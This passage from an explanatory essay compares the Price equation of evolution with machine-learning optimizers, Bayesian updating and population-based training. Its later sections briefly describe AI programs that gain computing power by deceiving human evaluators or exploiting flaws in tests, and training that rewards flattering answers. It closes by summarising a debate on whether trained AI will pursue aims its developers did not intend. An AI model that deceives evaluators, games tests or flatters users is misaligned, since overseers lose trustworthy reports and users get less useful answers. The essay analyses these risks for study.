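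This fills a gap in Frank's derivation, where the variance disappears and the learning rate has to replace it. Grimmer's learning rate is always the variance of a group. The engineer can still choose a lower rate by following a narrower group picked at random from the current one. But the narrower group's mean will differ from the old mean by chance, which is why Grimmer's simulations need random drift of a specific size. The engineer can raise the rate only as fast as mutation adds variance.

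Some optimizers therefore don't fit Grimmer's scheme, and Adam is one of them, for two reasons. First, its variance depends on the slope at the group's current position, but the modeller must choose the group's shape before knowing where its mean will land. Using the previous value of v fixes that. Momentum is the more serious problem because it keeps moving the parameters even when the slope is zero, and a population without fitness differences can move only by drift.

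His modified version, Adam-DLS, replaces momentum with extra variance in the direction of the past average. The table compares the two for a pair of parameters with a past average of (1, 0), u = 0.9 and a scaling of 0.05 for both. It leaves out drift and the start-up correction.

| Current slope | Adam's step | Adam-DLS's step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.05, 0) | (0.05, 0) |
| (0, 2) | (0.045, 0.01) | (0, 0.01) |
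| (−1, 0) | (0.04, 0) | (−0.05, 0) |

Adam and Adam-DLS take the same step when the slope matches the past average. When the slope reverses, Adam keeps moving in the old direction for a while, whereas Adam-DLS reverses immediately. Adam-DLS therefore does not average out noise along the direction of the past average, although averaging out noise is a large part of what momentum is for. In effect, it uses the full learning rate along that direction and a tenth of it in all others.

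Grimmer tested the method on the Rosenbrock function, a standard problem with a narrow, curving ridge that leads to a peak. Adam and Adam-DLS both climbed the ridge, while noisy gradient ascent mostly wandered at random. But his approximation required a learning rate of only 0.000003 for gradient ascent, with a mutation variance of 0.0001. At the point where he calculated that rate, ordinary gradient ascent would be stable with a rate up to about 200 times higher, so the test is weak evidence about gradient ascent in normal use. Adam-DLS multiplies its momentum term by a factor that is always 1 in Adam. In the test this factor averaged 0.91, with a standard deviation of 28, so individual steps often differed greatly from Adam's.

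He did not train a neural network, and he says he is not inventing a new optimizer. He aims to give biologists faster simulations of evolution. He also lists Muon among the methods that amount to a choice of variance. But Muon uses past gradients, which keep it moving when the current gradient is zero, so it would need the same kind of repair as Adam.

### Which optimizer does evolution use?

Vanchurin proposes a relation that measurements could contradict. Having identified a population's covariance matrix with the inverse of the metric, he asks how the metric g depends on κ, the covariance of random fluctuations in the fitness slopes. The simplest possibility is

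g = κᵃ.

An exponent a of 0 corresponds to stochastic gradient descent and an exponent of 1 to the natural gradient, while Adam and similar methods are close to ½. If the slope for one trait fluctuates with 16 times the variance of the slope for another, the first trait should have the same genetic variance as the second when a is 0, a quarter as much when a is ½, and a sixteenth as much when a is 1.

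Biologists have measured many genetic covariances, but Vanchurin says nobody has measured κ. Measuring it would require following populations over many generations and separating chance fluctuations from steady selection. He also derives that κ is twice the downward curvature of fitness once a population's covariances have stopped changing. Inverse curvature would then be the right metric, up to a constant factor, only if a is 1.

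The match with Adam is loose because Adam averages the whole squared slope, not just its fluctuations. If the slope were a steady 2 with no noise, κ would be zero. Vanchurin's formula would then leave only a small constant in the metric and give a very large step, while Adam would move by about 0.1. Vanchurin's paper doesn't test an optimizer.

### The Bayesian learning rule

A rival unification starts from Bayesian statistics instead of the Price equation. Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, keep a probability distribution over parameter vectors and adjust it by natural gradient steps to minimize

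average loss − entropy.

Entropy measures how spread out the distribution is. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the single best vector. For the one-parameter network, whose loss is ½(θ − 2)², a bell curve with variance v adds v/2 to the average loss and ½ log v to the entropy. The added loss minus the added entropy is smallest at v = 1, the inverse of the loss's curvature. Frank recommends inverse curvature as a good metric, whereas here it follows from the objective. The entropy term also prevents the variance from shrinking to zero, which would happen under selection without mutation.

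With a bell curve of mean m and inverse variance S, the rule for one parameter is

S′ = (1 − ρ)S + ρE(L″),

m′ = m − ρE(L′)/S′,

where L′ and L″ are the loss's first and second derivatives and ρ is a learning rate. Starting from a mean of 0.75, a variance of 0.4 and ρ = 0.4, S falls from 2.5 to 1.9 and the mean moves to about 1.01. Repeating the steps brings the mean to 2 and the variance to 1.

To recover gradient descent, Khan and Rue fix the variance at 1 and replace the average slope with the slope at the mean. The distribution is then imaginary, like Frank's population around a single vector, but Khan and Rue list the replacement as an approximation. Newton's method needs the same replacement and a learning rate of 1. Adam needs several more approximations, including squared slopes in place of second derivatives and a square root that doesn't follow from their rule. Unlike Frank's labels,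 these approximations show how far each optimizer is from the theory. Khan and Rue say they don't claim that the derivation explains why these algorithms work well.

Undoing the approximations gives new methods, and the Bayesian rule has been more successful at this than the evolutionary frameworks. The most successful of these methods is IVON. In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) found that it matches or beats Adam when training GPT-2 and image networks from scratch, with nearly the same amount of computation.

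IVON calculates the loss's slope at a randomly shifted copy of the parameters instead of at their mean. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) explains how IVON also estimates curvature from this slope, by multiplying it by the shift and dividing by the variance. For the one-parameter network at 0.75, with a variance of 0.01, shifts of +0.1 and −0.1 give slopes of −1.15 and −1.35. The resulting curvature estimates are −11.5 and 13.5, which average to exactly 1, the true curvature. This average is a covariance divided by a variance, the same regression slope as in the selection term, but with the loss's slope in place of fitness. Single estimates are very noisy, so IVON averages them over many steps.

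IVON's main advantage is better estimates of uncertainty. On one set of questions about audio recordings, *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports 89.0% accuracy with IVON and 88.6% with AdamW. The calibration error, the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 7.4 percentage points with IVON and 9.7 with AdamW. However, *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) reports that IVON performed poorly with larger learning rates when the researchers continued training a small language model.

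IVON's variance can also help a model explore. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers to each problem. With GRPO using AdamW, the models' average accuracies on six tests were 43.0% and 45.4%. Using IVON and dividing the answers among four randomly shifted copies of the model raised these averages to 44.0% and 46.9%. With a single shifted copy for all 16 answers, they were 42.7% and 46.2%, so IVON helped the first model only when several copies produced the answers.

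## What the transmission term stands for in each field

Frank derives the bias in his law, which includes momentum and weight decay, from the transmission term, E(wΔθ). In biology, the same term covers mutation and several other processes that have little in common with momentum. Its meaning depends on which items a researcher counts and which trait they track.

### Evolution

Mutation often makes offspring differ from their parents. If it makes plants taller as often as shorter, and by the same amount, the transmission term for height is zero on average, although the spread of heights grows. Mutation shifts the average height only if it is biased in one direction.

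A parent with one copy of a gene variant normally passes it to half of its offspring. In meiotic drive, the parent passes it to more than half. Suppose a fifth of a population carries one copy of a variant that reduces carriers' fertility by a tenth, but they pass it to 80% of their offspring. The variant's frequency starts at 0.1. Selection lowers it by 0.008 and transmission raises it by 0.055, so the variant spreads despite reducing fertility. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes a similar process inside yeast cells. Shortened mitochondrial genomes replicate faster than full-length ones and can become more common within a cell, even though they reduce the cell's fitness.

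Sexual reproduction also shuffles genes into new combinations. In the earlier example of two variants that protect against the same disease, selection raised the frequency of each from 0.5 to 0.6. Shuffling didn't change either frequency, so the transmission term for each variant is zero. But if the trait is having both variants, selection raises its frequency from 0.25 to 0.30 and shuffling then raises it to 0.36, so the transmission term is 0.06. The transmission term also includes differences in development between parents and offspring. The well-fed cows' daughters, for example, lost their mothers' advantage in milk yield because they didn't inherit the feed.

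When a biologist counts larger units, selection among the smaller units inside them becomes part of the transmission term, as it did for the viruses inside rabbits. Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, imagines a group of horse species in which small horses do better within each species, but the species with the largest horses lasts longest. Suppose three species average 100, 120 and 140 centimetres in height. The smallest dies out and the largest splits in two, while selection within species lowers the average height of every lineage by 2 centimetres. Selection among species adds 13.3 centimetres to the average across species, and transmission subtracts 2. If extinctions and splits took ten times as long, each lineage would lose 20 centimetres and the average across species would fall.

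In the 2011 paper, Frank argues that selection can shape something only if it gains information about the environment faster than imperfect transmission loses it. He took the idea from the biologist George Williams, who defined a gene as hereditary information on which selection acts several times faster than the information changes by itself. Suppose normal copies of a gene mutate into a harmful variant at a rate μ, and the variant lowers fitness by s. If q is the variant's frequency, then in each generation

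change due to selection = −sq(1 − q),

change due to mutation = μ(1 − q).

Selection against a variant and mutation that creates it cancel when the variant's frequency is μ/s, where μ is the mutation rate and s is the fraction by which the variant lowers fitness. If one copy in 100,000 mutates and the variant lowers fitness by 1%, its frequency settles at 0.1%. Selection is 500 times as strong as mutation when half the population has the variant, but weaker than mutation when the frequency is below 0.1%. If s is smaller than μ, mutation is stronger at every frequency and the normal gene eventually disappears.

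Williams's rule is therefore less simple than it sounds. At the balance point, selection is no stronger than mutation, yet 99.9% of the population still has the working gene. Frank considers the weaker claim that selection must be stronger under some conditions, but finds it unsatisfying as a rule. He prefers to study each case separately, using the ratio of the two forces.

### Bayesian inference

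The mechanic's plain Bayesian update had no transmission term for the number of worn bearings. But the engine may change before the next start. Suppose it has two bearings and, if at least one is still good, there is a 10% chance that one more wears out by then. After the knock, the mechanic assigns half of the probability to hypotheses with at least one good bearing. The expected number of worn bearings therefore rises from 1.25 to 1.30, and this increase of 0.05 is the transmission term.

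A Kalman filter does this for quantities that change continuously. It represents its estimate as a bell curve, corrects it after each measurement, and then predicts how the quantity will change before the next one. Suppose a cup of tea loses a tenth of its excess heat every minute. The filter estimates that the tea is 20 degrees warmer than the room, with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with the same error variance shows it to be 23 degrees warmer. The correction raises the estimate to 21.5, so the selection term is 1.5. The prediction multiplies this estimate by 0.9, giving 19.35, so the transmission term is −2.15. Random draughts would act like unbiased mutation, making the prediction less certain without changing its average.

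Frank writes only the correction as a metric times a force, here 4 × 3/8. He uses the prediction step to calculate the next metric, but his formula for the change in the estimate doesn't include the drop of 2.15. That drop would belong in the bias.

His treatment of variational Bayes gives the transmission term another meaning. Variational Bayes is a method for cases where the exact posterior takes too much computation. The program chooses an approximate posterior, q̂, from a limited family of distributions by maximizing a score called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

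ELBO = average log-likelihood under q̂ − KL(q̂‖q).

The first part rewards hypotheses that explain the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior, q. Frank gets both parts from the Price equation by giving each hypothesis a trait that starts as its log-likelihood and ends as its log-likelihood minus log(q̂/q). The selection term is then the gain in average log-likelihood, and the transmission term is −KL(q̂‖q).

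If q̂ is the mechanic's exact posterior, selection adds 0.5 bits to the ELBO and transmission subtracts 0.25, so the ELBO rises from −1.57 to −1.32. This is its maximum, the base-2 logarithm of the overall probability of a knock. If the mechanic instead became certain that two bearings were worn, the average log-likelihood would rise by 1.25 bits, but the penalty would be 2 bits.

The penalty appears in the transmission term only because Frank writes it into the later trait values. He notes that "we are free to choose the trait values", and other choices give other results for the same update.

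| Trait | Selection term | Transmission term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of worn bearings | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Log-likelihood, in bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Trait whose average is the ELBO, in bits | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log-likelihood, reset afterwards to its old average, in bits | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Frank uses the last trait to make the two terms balance, as in d'Alembert's principle. The mechanic's probabilities change in the same way in all four rows. The −2.15 for the tea comes from a real loss of heat, whereas the −0.25 and −0.5 come from changing how each hypothesis is scored.

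### Two readings of one training step

Suppose the one-parameter network is at θ = 0.75, where the slope of performance is 1.25, and its optimizer uses momentum and weight decay. The learning rate is 0.4. The previous average slope is 1.5, and the optimizer gives it a weight of 0.2 and the current slope a weight of 0.8. The current slope contributes 0.4 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 0.40 to the step, and momentum contributes 0.4 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.12. Weight decay, with a strength of 0.1, contributes −0.4 × 0.1 × 0.75 = −0.03. The parameter moves by 0.49.

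| | Population of one | Frank's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Selection term, or metric times force | 0 | 0.40 |
| Transmission term, or bias | 0.49 | 0.09 |

In a population of one, the covariance is zero, so the first reading counts the whole step as transmission. Frank instead groups the contributions by source, assigning the part that follows the current slope to selection and the rest to bias.

Whether a change counts as selection or transmission depends on whether variants existed and changed in frequency. Here there was only one parameter vector, so the literal Price equation puts the whole change in the transmission term. Frank's reading, which substitutes a learning rate for the missing variance, is useful for comparing optimizers. For a language model, a researcher can instead treat the possible answers as the population, as Soubki and colleagues did, which makes a training step a case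 of selection.

The literal reading also shows that transmission need not be a loss, because in ordinary training everything the network learns from its data enters through the transmission term. By contrast, Frank wrote in his 2009 paper that this term has nothing to do with the information a population gains about its environment through selection.

### Copying networks while they learn

Population-based training has both a selection term and a transmission term without reinterpretation. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that trains many networks at once by gradient descent, each with its own hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). At intervals the program compares the networks' scores. In one version, it replaces the weights and hyperparameters of each network in the bottom 20% with those of a random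 network in the top 20%. It then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, and training continues.

The table shows one round with five networks and invented scores. The program replaces B, the worst network after training, with a copy of A, the best.

| Network | Score before | Gain from training | Score after training | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 16 | 66 | 2 |
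| B | 52 | 2 | 54 | 0 |
| C | 54 | 4 | 58 | 1 |
| D | 56 | 4 | 60 | 1 |
| E | 58 | 4 | 62 | 1 |

Over the whole round, the average score rises from 54 to 62.4, with a selection term of −0.4 and a transmission term of 8.8. The program copied A, the best network after training, but the selection term is negative because the equation uses the scores from before training, when A was the worst.

Applying the equation separately to training and copying gives a different split. Training adds 6.0, all of it transmission, and copying adds 2.4, all of it selection. Each term differs by 2.8 between the two accounts. This difference is Cov(w, Δθ), which Okasha and Otsuka found to belong to both causes. The two-stage account is better for judging whether copying helped, because the program chose which networks to copy after training them.

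Jaderberg and colleagues compared their method with training the same number of networks independently with random hyperparameters. Their method raised the best network's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of three-dimensional tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on small *StarCraft II* tasks. In the three-dimensional tasks, copying weights alone helped somewhat, but copying both weights and hyperparameters worked best.

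Changing the hyperparameters is a kind of mutation, and whether it is biased depends on the scale used to measure them. The factors 1.2 and 0.8 average 1, so the expected learning rate stays the same, but its average logarithm falls with each copy by the equivalent of about a 2% decrease in the learning rate. For networks that generate images, Jaderberg and colleagues used factors of 2 and 0.5, which leave the average logarithm unchanged but raise the expected learning rate by 25%.

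Copying whichever network is currently ahead can favor early gains over the final result. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, and that population-based training can produce worse networks than these schedules do. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (November 2026) applies population-based training to language models.

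### Inheriting what a parent learned

In population-based training, a copy inherits everything its parent learned. Animals don't genetically inherit what their parents learned, but Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, showed that learning can still speed up evolution. This is called the Baldwin effect, after a psychologist who proposed it in 1896. In their simulation, each organism has 20 genes, one for each possible connection in a small neural network. Only one of about a million arrangements improves fitness. A gene can make its connection present (1) or absent (0), or leave it to learning (?).

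*Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes the simulation with all 1s as the correct arrangement. There are 1,000 organisms, and at first half of their genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. Each organism can try up to 1,000 random settings of its ? genes. Organisms that find the correct arrangement sooner are more likely to become parents.

An organism with ten 1s and ten ?s has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each trial, and about a 62% chance over its lifetime. An organism with even one 0 can never succeed. Learning therefore gives organisms with part of the answer an advantage over those with a wrong gene. After about 20 generations the 0s had disappeared, and about 55% of the genes were 1 and 45% were ?. Hinton and Nowlan found that evolution without learning never solved the problem. Most of the remaining ?s persisted because a few trials are usually enough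 to set the last few connections.

If the trait is the number of genes fixed at 1, a successful parent's ten learned settings add nothing to the transmission term, because its offspring inherit those genes as ?. Learning changes only the parent's fitness, so it acts through the selection term. If offspring inherited the learned settings, the parent's Δθ would be 10 and the transmission term would include it.

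Hinton and Nowlan thought this kind of inheritance would be very difficult in animals, because it would require working out which genes produce the learned behaviour. A program that copies a network's weights avoids this problem because it copies the same weights it trains. But Frank also describes a method by Fernando and colleagues in which networks train by gradient descent and pass on only the starting weights and settings they inherited. In that method the gradient steps affect fitness, whereas in population-based training the same steps count as transmission.

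*Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* notes that trying random settings isn't really learning. Houghton got an effect similar to Hinton and Nowlan's without any learning, by rewarding groups of four organisms that had all 20 correct genes between them. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that their effect is of little interest if evolution could already find a gradual path to the solution.

### AI systems that design their successors

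In biology, mutation is mostly random and usually harmful. Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* instead considers programs that design the next generation themselves. People decide each program's fitness, which is how much computing power its descendants receive, but the program determines what those descendants are like. The possible programs form a branching tree, and a lineage never returns to an earlier design.

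When the trait is fitness, the transmission term is the average effect of redesign, which can be positive or negative. If each generation has only one program, the selection term is zero, as it is for a single network in training. If each program designs a worse successor, fitness can fall towards zero.

Mean fitness can also fall when the population contains more than one program. Suppose half the population is program A, with fitness 2, and half is program B, with fitness 1.5. A designs successors with fitness 1 that only reproduce their own kind, while B's successors are as fit as B. Selection raises mean fitness by 0.04, but redesign lowers it by 0.57, so the mean falls from 1.75 to 1.21. B's lineage eventually takes over, although A was fitter at the start. Harris measures a lineage's long-run success by the geometric mean, over many generations, of its average fitness. This is 1 for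 A's lineage and 1.5 for B's.

He proves that mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and makes only copies of itself. If a fifth of A's successors were locked copies, they would outnumber B's lineage by the sixth generation. Locking works because it makes the transmission term zero for part of the population, so later redesigns can't undo that part's gains. If fitness has no upper limit, unfit programs may repeatedly make up a large share of the population even with locking.

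High fitness isn't necessarily good for people. Harris considers a case where programs gain computing power both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. If the two gains are additive and programs inherit the two traits independently, under the same conditions both traits approach their highest reachable levels. He suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing specifically from deceiving human evaluators. His model doesn't let programs communicate, combine their designs or change how they design successors in response to other programs or people.

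## Differences between selection and training that the equation leaves out

Frank's best argument that selection and training work alike is in his 2026 article on causal attribution. He argues that both processes trace success back to particular parts of a system, one part at a time, as if the other parts stayed fixed. This argument doesn't depend on momentum or metrics.

### Credit for success

Engineers assign credit with backpropagation, which calculates the slopes for gradient descent. It works backwards from the score using the chain rule of calculus, multiplying the effects of each link between a weight and the score. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. With an input of 1, a = 0.5 and b = 2, the output is 1. If the correct output is 2 and the score is −½(2 − output)², the score rises at a rate of 1 as the output rises. The output rises at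 a rate of 2 with a and 0.5 with b. Multiplying each of these rates by 1 gives slopes of 2 for a and 0.5 for b.

Each slope measures the effect of changing one weight while the other stays the same, but a training step changes both. With a learning rate of 0.1, a rises to 0.7 and b to 2.05. Changing a alone would raise the output by 0.4 and changing b alone by 0.025, but changing both raises it by 0.435, which is 0.01 more than the sum of the separate effects. Frank acknowledges that interactions like this make it harder to assign credit in both fields, though he thinks the results are usually good enough. Fisher's average effects leave out these interactions in the same way.

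The same algebra appears in economics as the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits a wage gap between two groups. Suppose hourly pay in the first group is 10 plus 2 for each year of schooling, and its members average 12 years. In the second group, pay is 10 plus 1.5 for each year, and members average 10 years. Average pay is then 34 in the first group and 25 in the second. The difference in schooling accounts for 2 × 2 = 4 of the gap, and the difference in pay per year of schooling accounts for 0.5 × 10 = 5. Economists often care most about the second part, because it may reflect discrimination, while Fisher cared about the first. The split changes to 3 and 6 if the difference in schooling is valued at the second group's rate instead.

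Frank calls this kind of split "purely a description of change with no explicit causal meaning". He adds that it takes on causal meaning only when someone interprets the slopes as effects and chooses what to hold fixed.

### Calculating a slope and estimating one

An engineer knows every connection in the network, so backpropagation can calculate the actual effect of a small change in each weight on the score for a batch of data, even if nobody has run the network with a different weight. Selection depends instead on which organisms happened to exist and how many offspring they left.

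Suppose half the organisms in a clonal population carry gene variants A and B and leave two offspring each, while the other half carry neither and leave one each. Both variants rise in frequency from one-half to two-thirds. Even if A causes the whole difference in offspring and B does nothing, no analysis of these organisms could show it, because the variants always occur together. If A and B were weights in a network and B had no effect on the loss, backpropagation would give B a slope of zero.

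Sexual reproduction reduces this problem by separating A from B in some of the offspring. Frank cites Lee and Chow (2013), who showed that Fisher's average effect corresponds to the result of intervening on a gene, as in a randomized experiment. Even then, if organisms leave one offspring on average, with ordinary random variation, a biologist would need about 80,000 carriers and 80,000 non-carriers to tell a 1% advantage from chance.

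The gradients that backpropagation computes are exact only for very small changes, and only for the loss function that the engineer specified. An organism's number of offspring, by contrast, reflects everything that affected its survival and reproduction, including factors that nobody has thought to model.

### Two systems with the same description

Even when all the slopes are correct, very different systems can have the same metric, force and bias. Suppose performance is

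U = 0.1 + 0.4θ² − 0.2θ⁴.

This curve has two peaks of height 0.3, at θ = −1 and θ = 1, and a valley of height 0.1 between them at θ = 0. Half of a population of clones is on each peak. A one-parameter network with a learning rate of 1 is at the bottom of the valley.

| | Population | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or position | 0 | 0 |
| Metric | 1 (variance) | 1 (learning rate) |
| Force | 0 | 0 |
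| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Change in mean or position | 0 | 0 |
| Average performance | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Frank argues that the metric, force and bias are enough to calculate the movement, and this holds here, since neither system moves. But the population performs three times as well as the network. They also respond differently to a small disturbance. If chance raises the share of clones at θ = 1 to 55%, the population's mean becomes 0.1 and stays there, because the two types still do equally well. If noise moves the network to 0.1, its next step takes it to 0.18, and it eventually climbs to 1.

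How the population reproduces also matters. Suppose its members mate at random and each offspring's θ is midway between its parents'. Half of the matings then pair parents from opposite peaks and put their offspring in the valley, so average performance falls to 0.2. The mean of θ is still 0, and both terms of the Price equation for θ are zero, as they were for the clones.

Real networks can have valleys like this one. In the network with two weights, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both turn an input of 1 into the target output of 1. Their average, (0, 0), gives an output of 0, and both slopes there are zero.

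If we took performance as the trait, we would immediately see a difference between the population and the network, and a full list of types and scores would let us predict what the clones do next. The equation can include these missing facts, but someone has to supply them, as with dynamic sufficiency.

### Where new variants come from

Mutation produces variants whether or not they help, while gradient descent calculates one direction and follows it. Grimmer illustrates the difference with a landscape shaped like a maze, with perfectly flat corridors and lethal walls. A network following the slope would never leave its starting point, because the slope in a corridor is zero. A large population escapes without relying on luck, because mutation spreads it along the corridors. Mutants that enter the walls die, and some descendants eventually reach the exit.

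A modeller can add assumptions about the size and direction of mutations to the Price equation, as Grimmer does. For gradient descent, the corresponding assumptions are the rule that turns a gradient into a step and the noise from random batches of data.

### Who sets the metric

Frank pointed out in 2025 that natural processes set a population's covariance matrix, whereas the designer of an algorithm chooses its metric. Vanchurin likewise describes efficient learning algorithms as the result of selecting a metric.

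Suppose performance rises by 1 for each unit of x and by 3 for each unit of y, but the population varies only in x, with a variance of 0.4. Selection then raises the average x by 0.4 and leaves the average y unchanged, so performance rises by 0.4. Gradient learning with a learning rate of 0.4 raises x by 0.4 and y by 1.2, so performance rises by 4.

One can add a rule for how the metric changes, but it has consequences that the single-step formula doesn't show. In Grimmer's evolutionary version, halving the learning rate from 1 to 0.5 adds random drift with a variance of 0.5, on top of the drift that balances mutation, whereas an engineer can halve a learning rate without side effects.

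It may also be wrong to treat the metric and the force as separate causes. Grimmer imagines a population climbing both arms of a U-shaped corridor. As the arms fill, the population's variance keeps growing, but the average slope of fitness falls enough to offset the growing variance, so the climb stays steady. Assuming a constant slope would lead someone to predict that the climb speeds up.

### How much information a step uses

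Each organism provides selection with one number, its count of surviving offspring, while backpropagation computes the slope of the error with respect to every weight. Estimating these slopes for a billion weights by changing one weight at a time would require running the network a billion and one times. Backpropagation computes them all with roughly the computation of three runs.

Selection is also limited in how far it can change a population in one generation. If no type more than doubles its share, the information gain KL(q′‖q) is at most 1 bit, however many genes the organisms have. A billion slopes provide fewer than a billion independent facts, since many of them overlap and all of them change as the weights move. Even so, a training step can adjust far more things separately than a round of selection can.

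The Price equation has the same form whether the slope is calculated from ten organisms or is an exact derivative. The noise term can include part of this difference if we assume a number of organisms or a batch size.

### Whether the score exists in advance

An engineer specifies the loss before training starts, whereas fitness in nature is determined afterwards by which organisms survived, and it can depend on what other organisms are present. Grimmer assumes that the user specifies fitness in advance and that it doesn't depend on how common each type is. This lets him split a population into groups, follow each separately and recombine them in proportion to their growth. The method would fail for plants that shade one another, because each group's growth would depend on the others.

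We can add a known score to the Price equation by assuming a formula for U, and add crowding by letting U depend on the frequencies. A training score can also differ from what the engineer wants, a problem natural selection doesn't have because nobody intended its results. In the earlier example of a reward model, training shifted a language model's answers from plain towards flattering ones and raised the average score from 2 to 2.75. If the real usefulness of plain, padded and flattering answers is 2, 1 and 0, average usefulness fell from 1.25 to 0.75. The equation describes that fall exactly if usefulness is treated as a separate trait, but this requires someone to measure usefulness.

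### What produces the score

The Price equation describes each type by its frequency, traits and fitness, but not by how it works internally. Suppose one program adds numbers, and another looks up the answer in a table of the 100 sums of two single digits. If the training questions include only those sums, both programs score perfectly and have a relative fitness of 1. The selection term is zero for every trait that distinguishes them. Their answers differ only on sums outside the table, such as 12 + 7.

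An added assumption helps less here. A researcher who suspects the problem can treat "correct on larger sums" as a trait and track its average. But predicting whether training will produce adders or lookup tables requires a theory of how weights produce answers and which solutions training reaches first. Biologists similarly need a theory of development to predict how a change in a gene will affect an animal's behaviour.

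### Is gradient descent cumulative selection?

Some biologists and philosophers think selection requires a population. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, disagrees and counts stochastic gradient descent as selection. His three conditions for cumulative selection are that a system's features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each new state lasts about as long as the recent ones did.

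His main example, adapted from Richard Dawkins, is a single combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second until every letter is right at once should expect to wait about 10²⁵ years. The lock never reproduces, but if each wheel stops when it shows the right letter, the wait falls to about a minute and a half. Even if the letters have to come right in order, it is only about ten minutes.

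Arthur argues that a network in training meets the same conditions. Random batches make its parameters vary, its steps become smaller near the best values, and a small learning rate keeps each state close to the last. For example, the network with a best value of 2 and a learning rate of 0.4 moves by 0.5 at θ = 0.75 but by only 0.04 at θ = 1.9, so it stays longer in the better region. He answers the objection that selection needs a population by saying that a diner can select a dish from a single menu.

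The lock supports him on that point, but it improves for a different reason from the network. Its wheels turn at random and the right letters stay, so it couldn't improve without the random turning. An engineer can take the randomness out of gradient descent by using all the data at every step, and the network still moves to 2 because the slope points there. Arthur acknowledges that the gradient biases the variation, but he thinks including biased search does little harm and compares it to selective breeding. Breeders, however, choose among animals that already differ, whereas backpropagation calculates which change would help.

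How long a state lasts is also a poor measure of how well it performs, yet Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer. The network in the valley between two peaks stays there until something disturbs it, because the slope is zero, even though every nearby position is better. The Adam optimizer trains the same networks, but it would fit Arthur's second condition badly for much of a training run, because far from the best value its steps hardly shrink when the slope does.

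Gradient descent can give a weight a value that none of the initial weights had, as when a weight starts at 0.1 and ends at 3. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead describes gradient descent as strong selection on a network's random initial weights, with no built-in way to create new variation. That would make training close to what Arthur calls a progressive sieve, which he excludes from cumulative selection. Such a sieve only sorts what is already there, as when gravel falls through finer and finer meshes.

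Some training without a population does resemble the lock. Grimmer discusses a method in which a program changes a network's weights at random and keeps or rejects each change according to the score. On average, this approximates gradient descent with added noise. Testing random variants is therefore a better criterion for selection than having a population. The lock and evolution strategies meet this criterion, but ordinary gradient descent does not, even when it follows the same average path.

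### Arguments about AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the summary in *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy*, they argue that evolution optimized humans purely for reproduction, yet people are happy to use condoms, so there is little reason to expect gradient descent to give an AI the aims its developers want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing that an organism learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network. They therefore expect training to shape an AI's behaviour much more predictably. The Price equation applies to both processes, but it can't settle whether AI will repeat what happened in human evolution, because it holds whether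 or not a system's motives match its score and doesn't describe how genes or weights give rise to motives.
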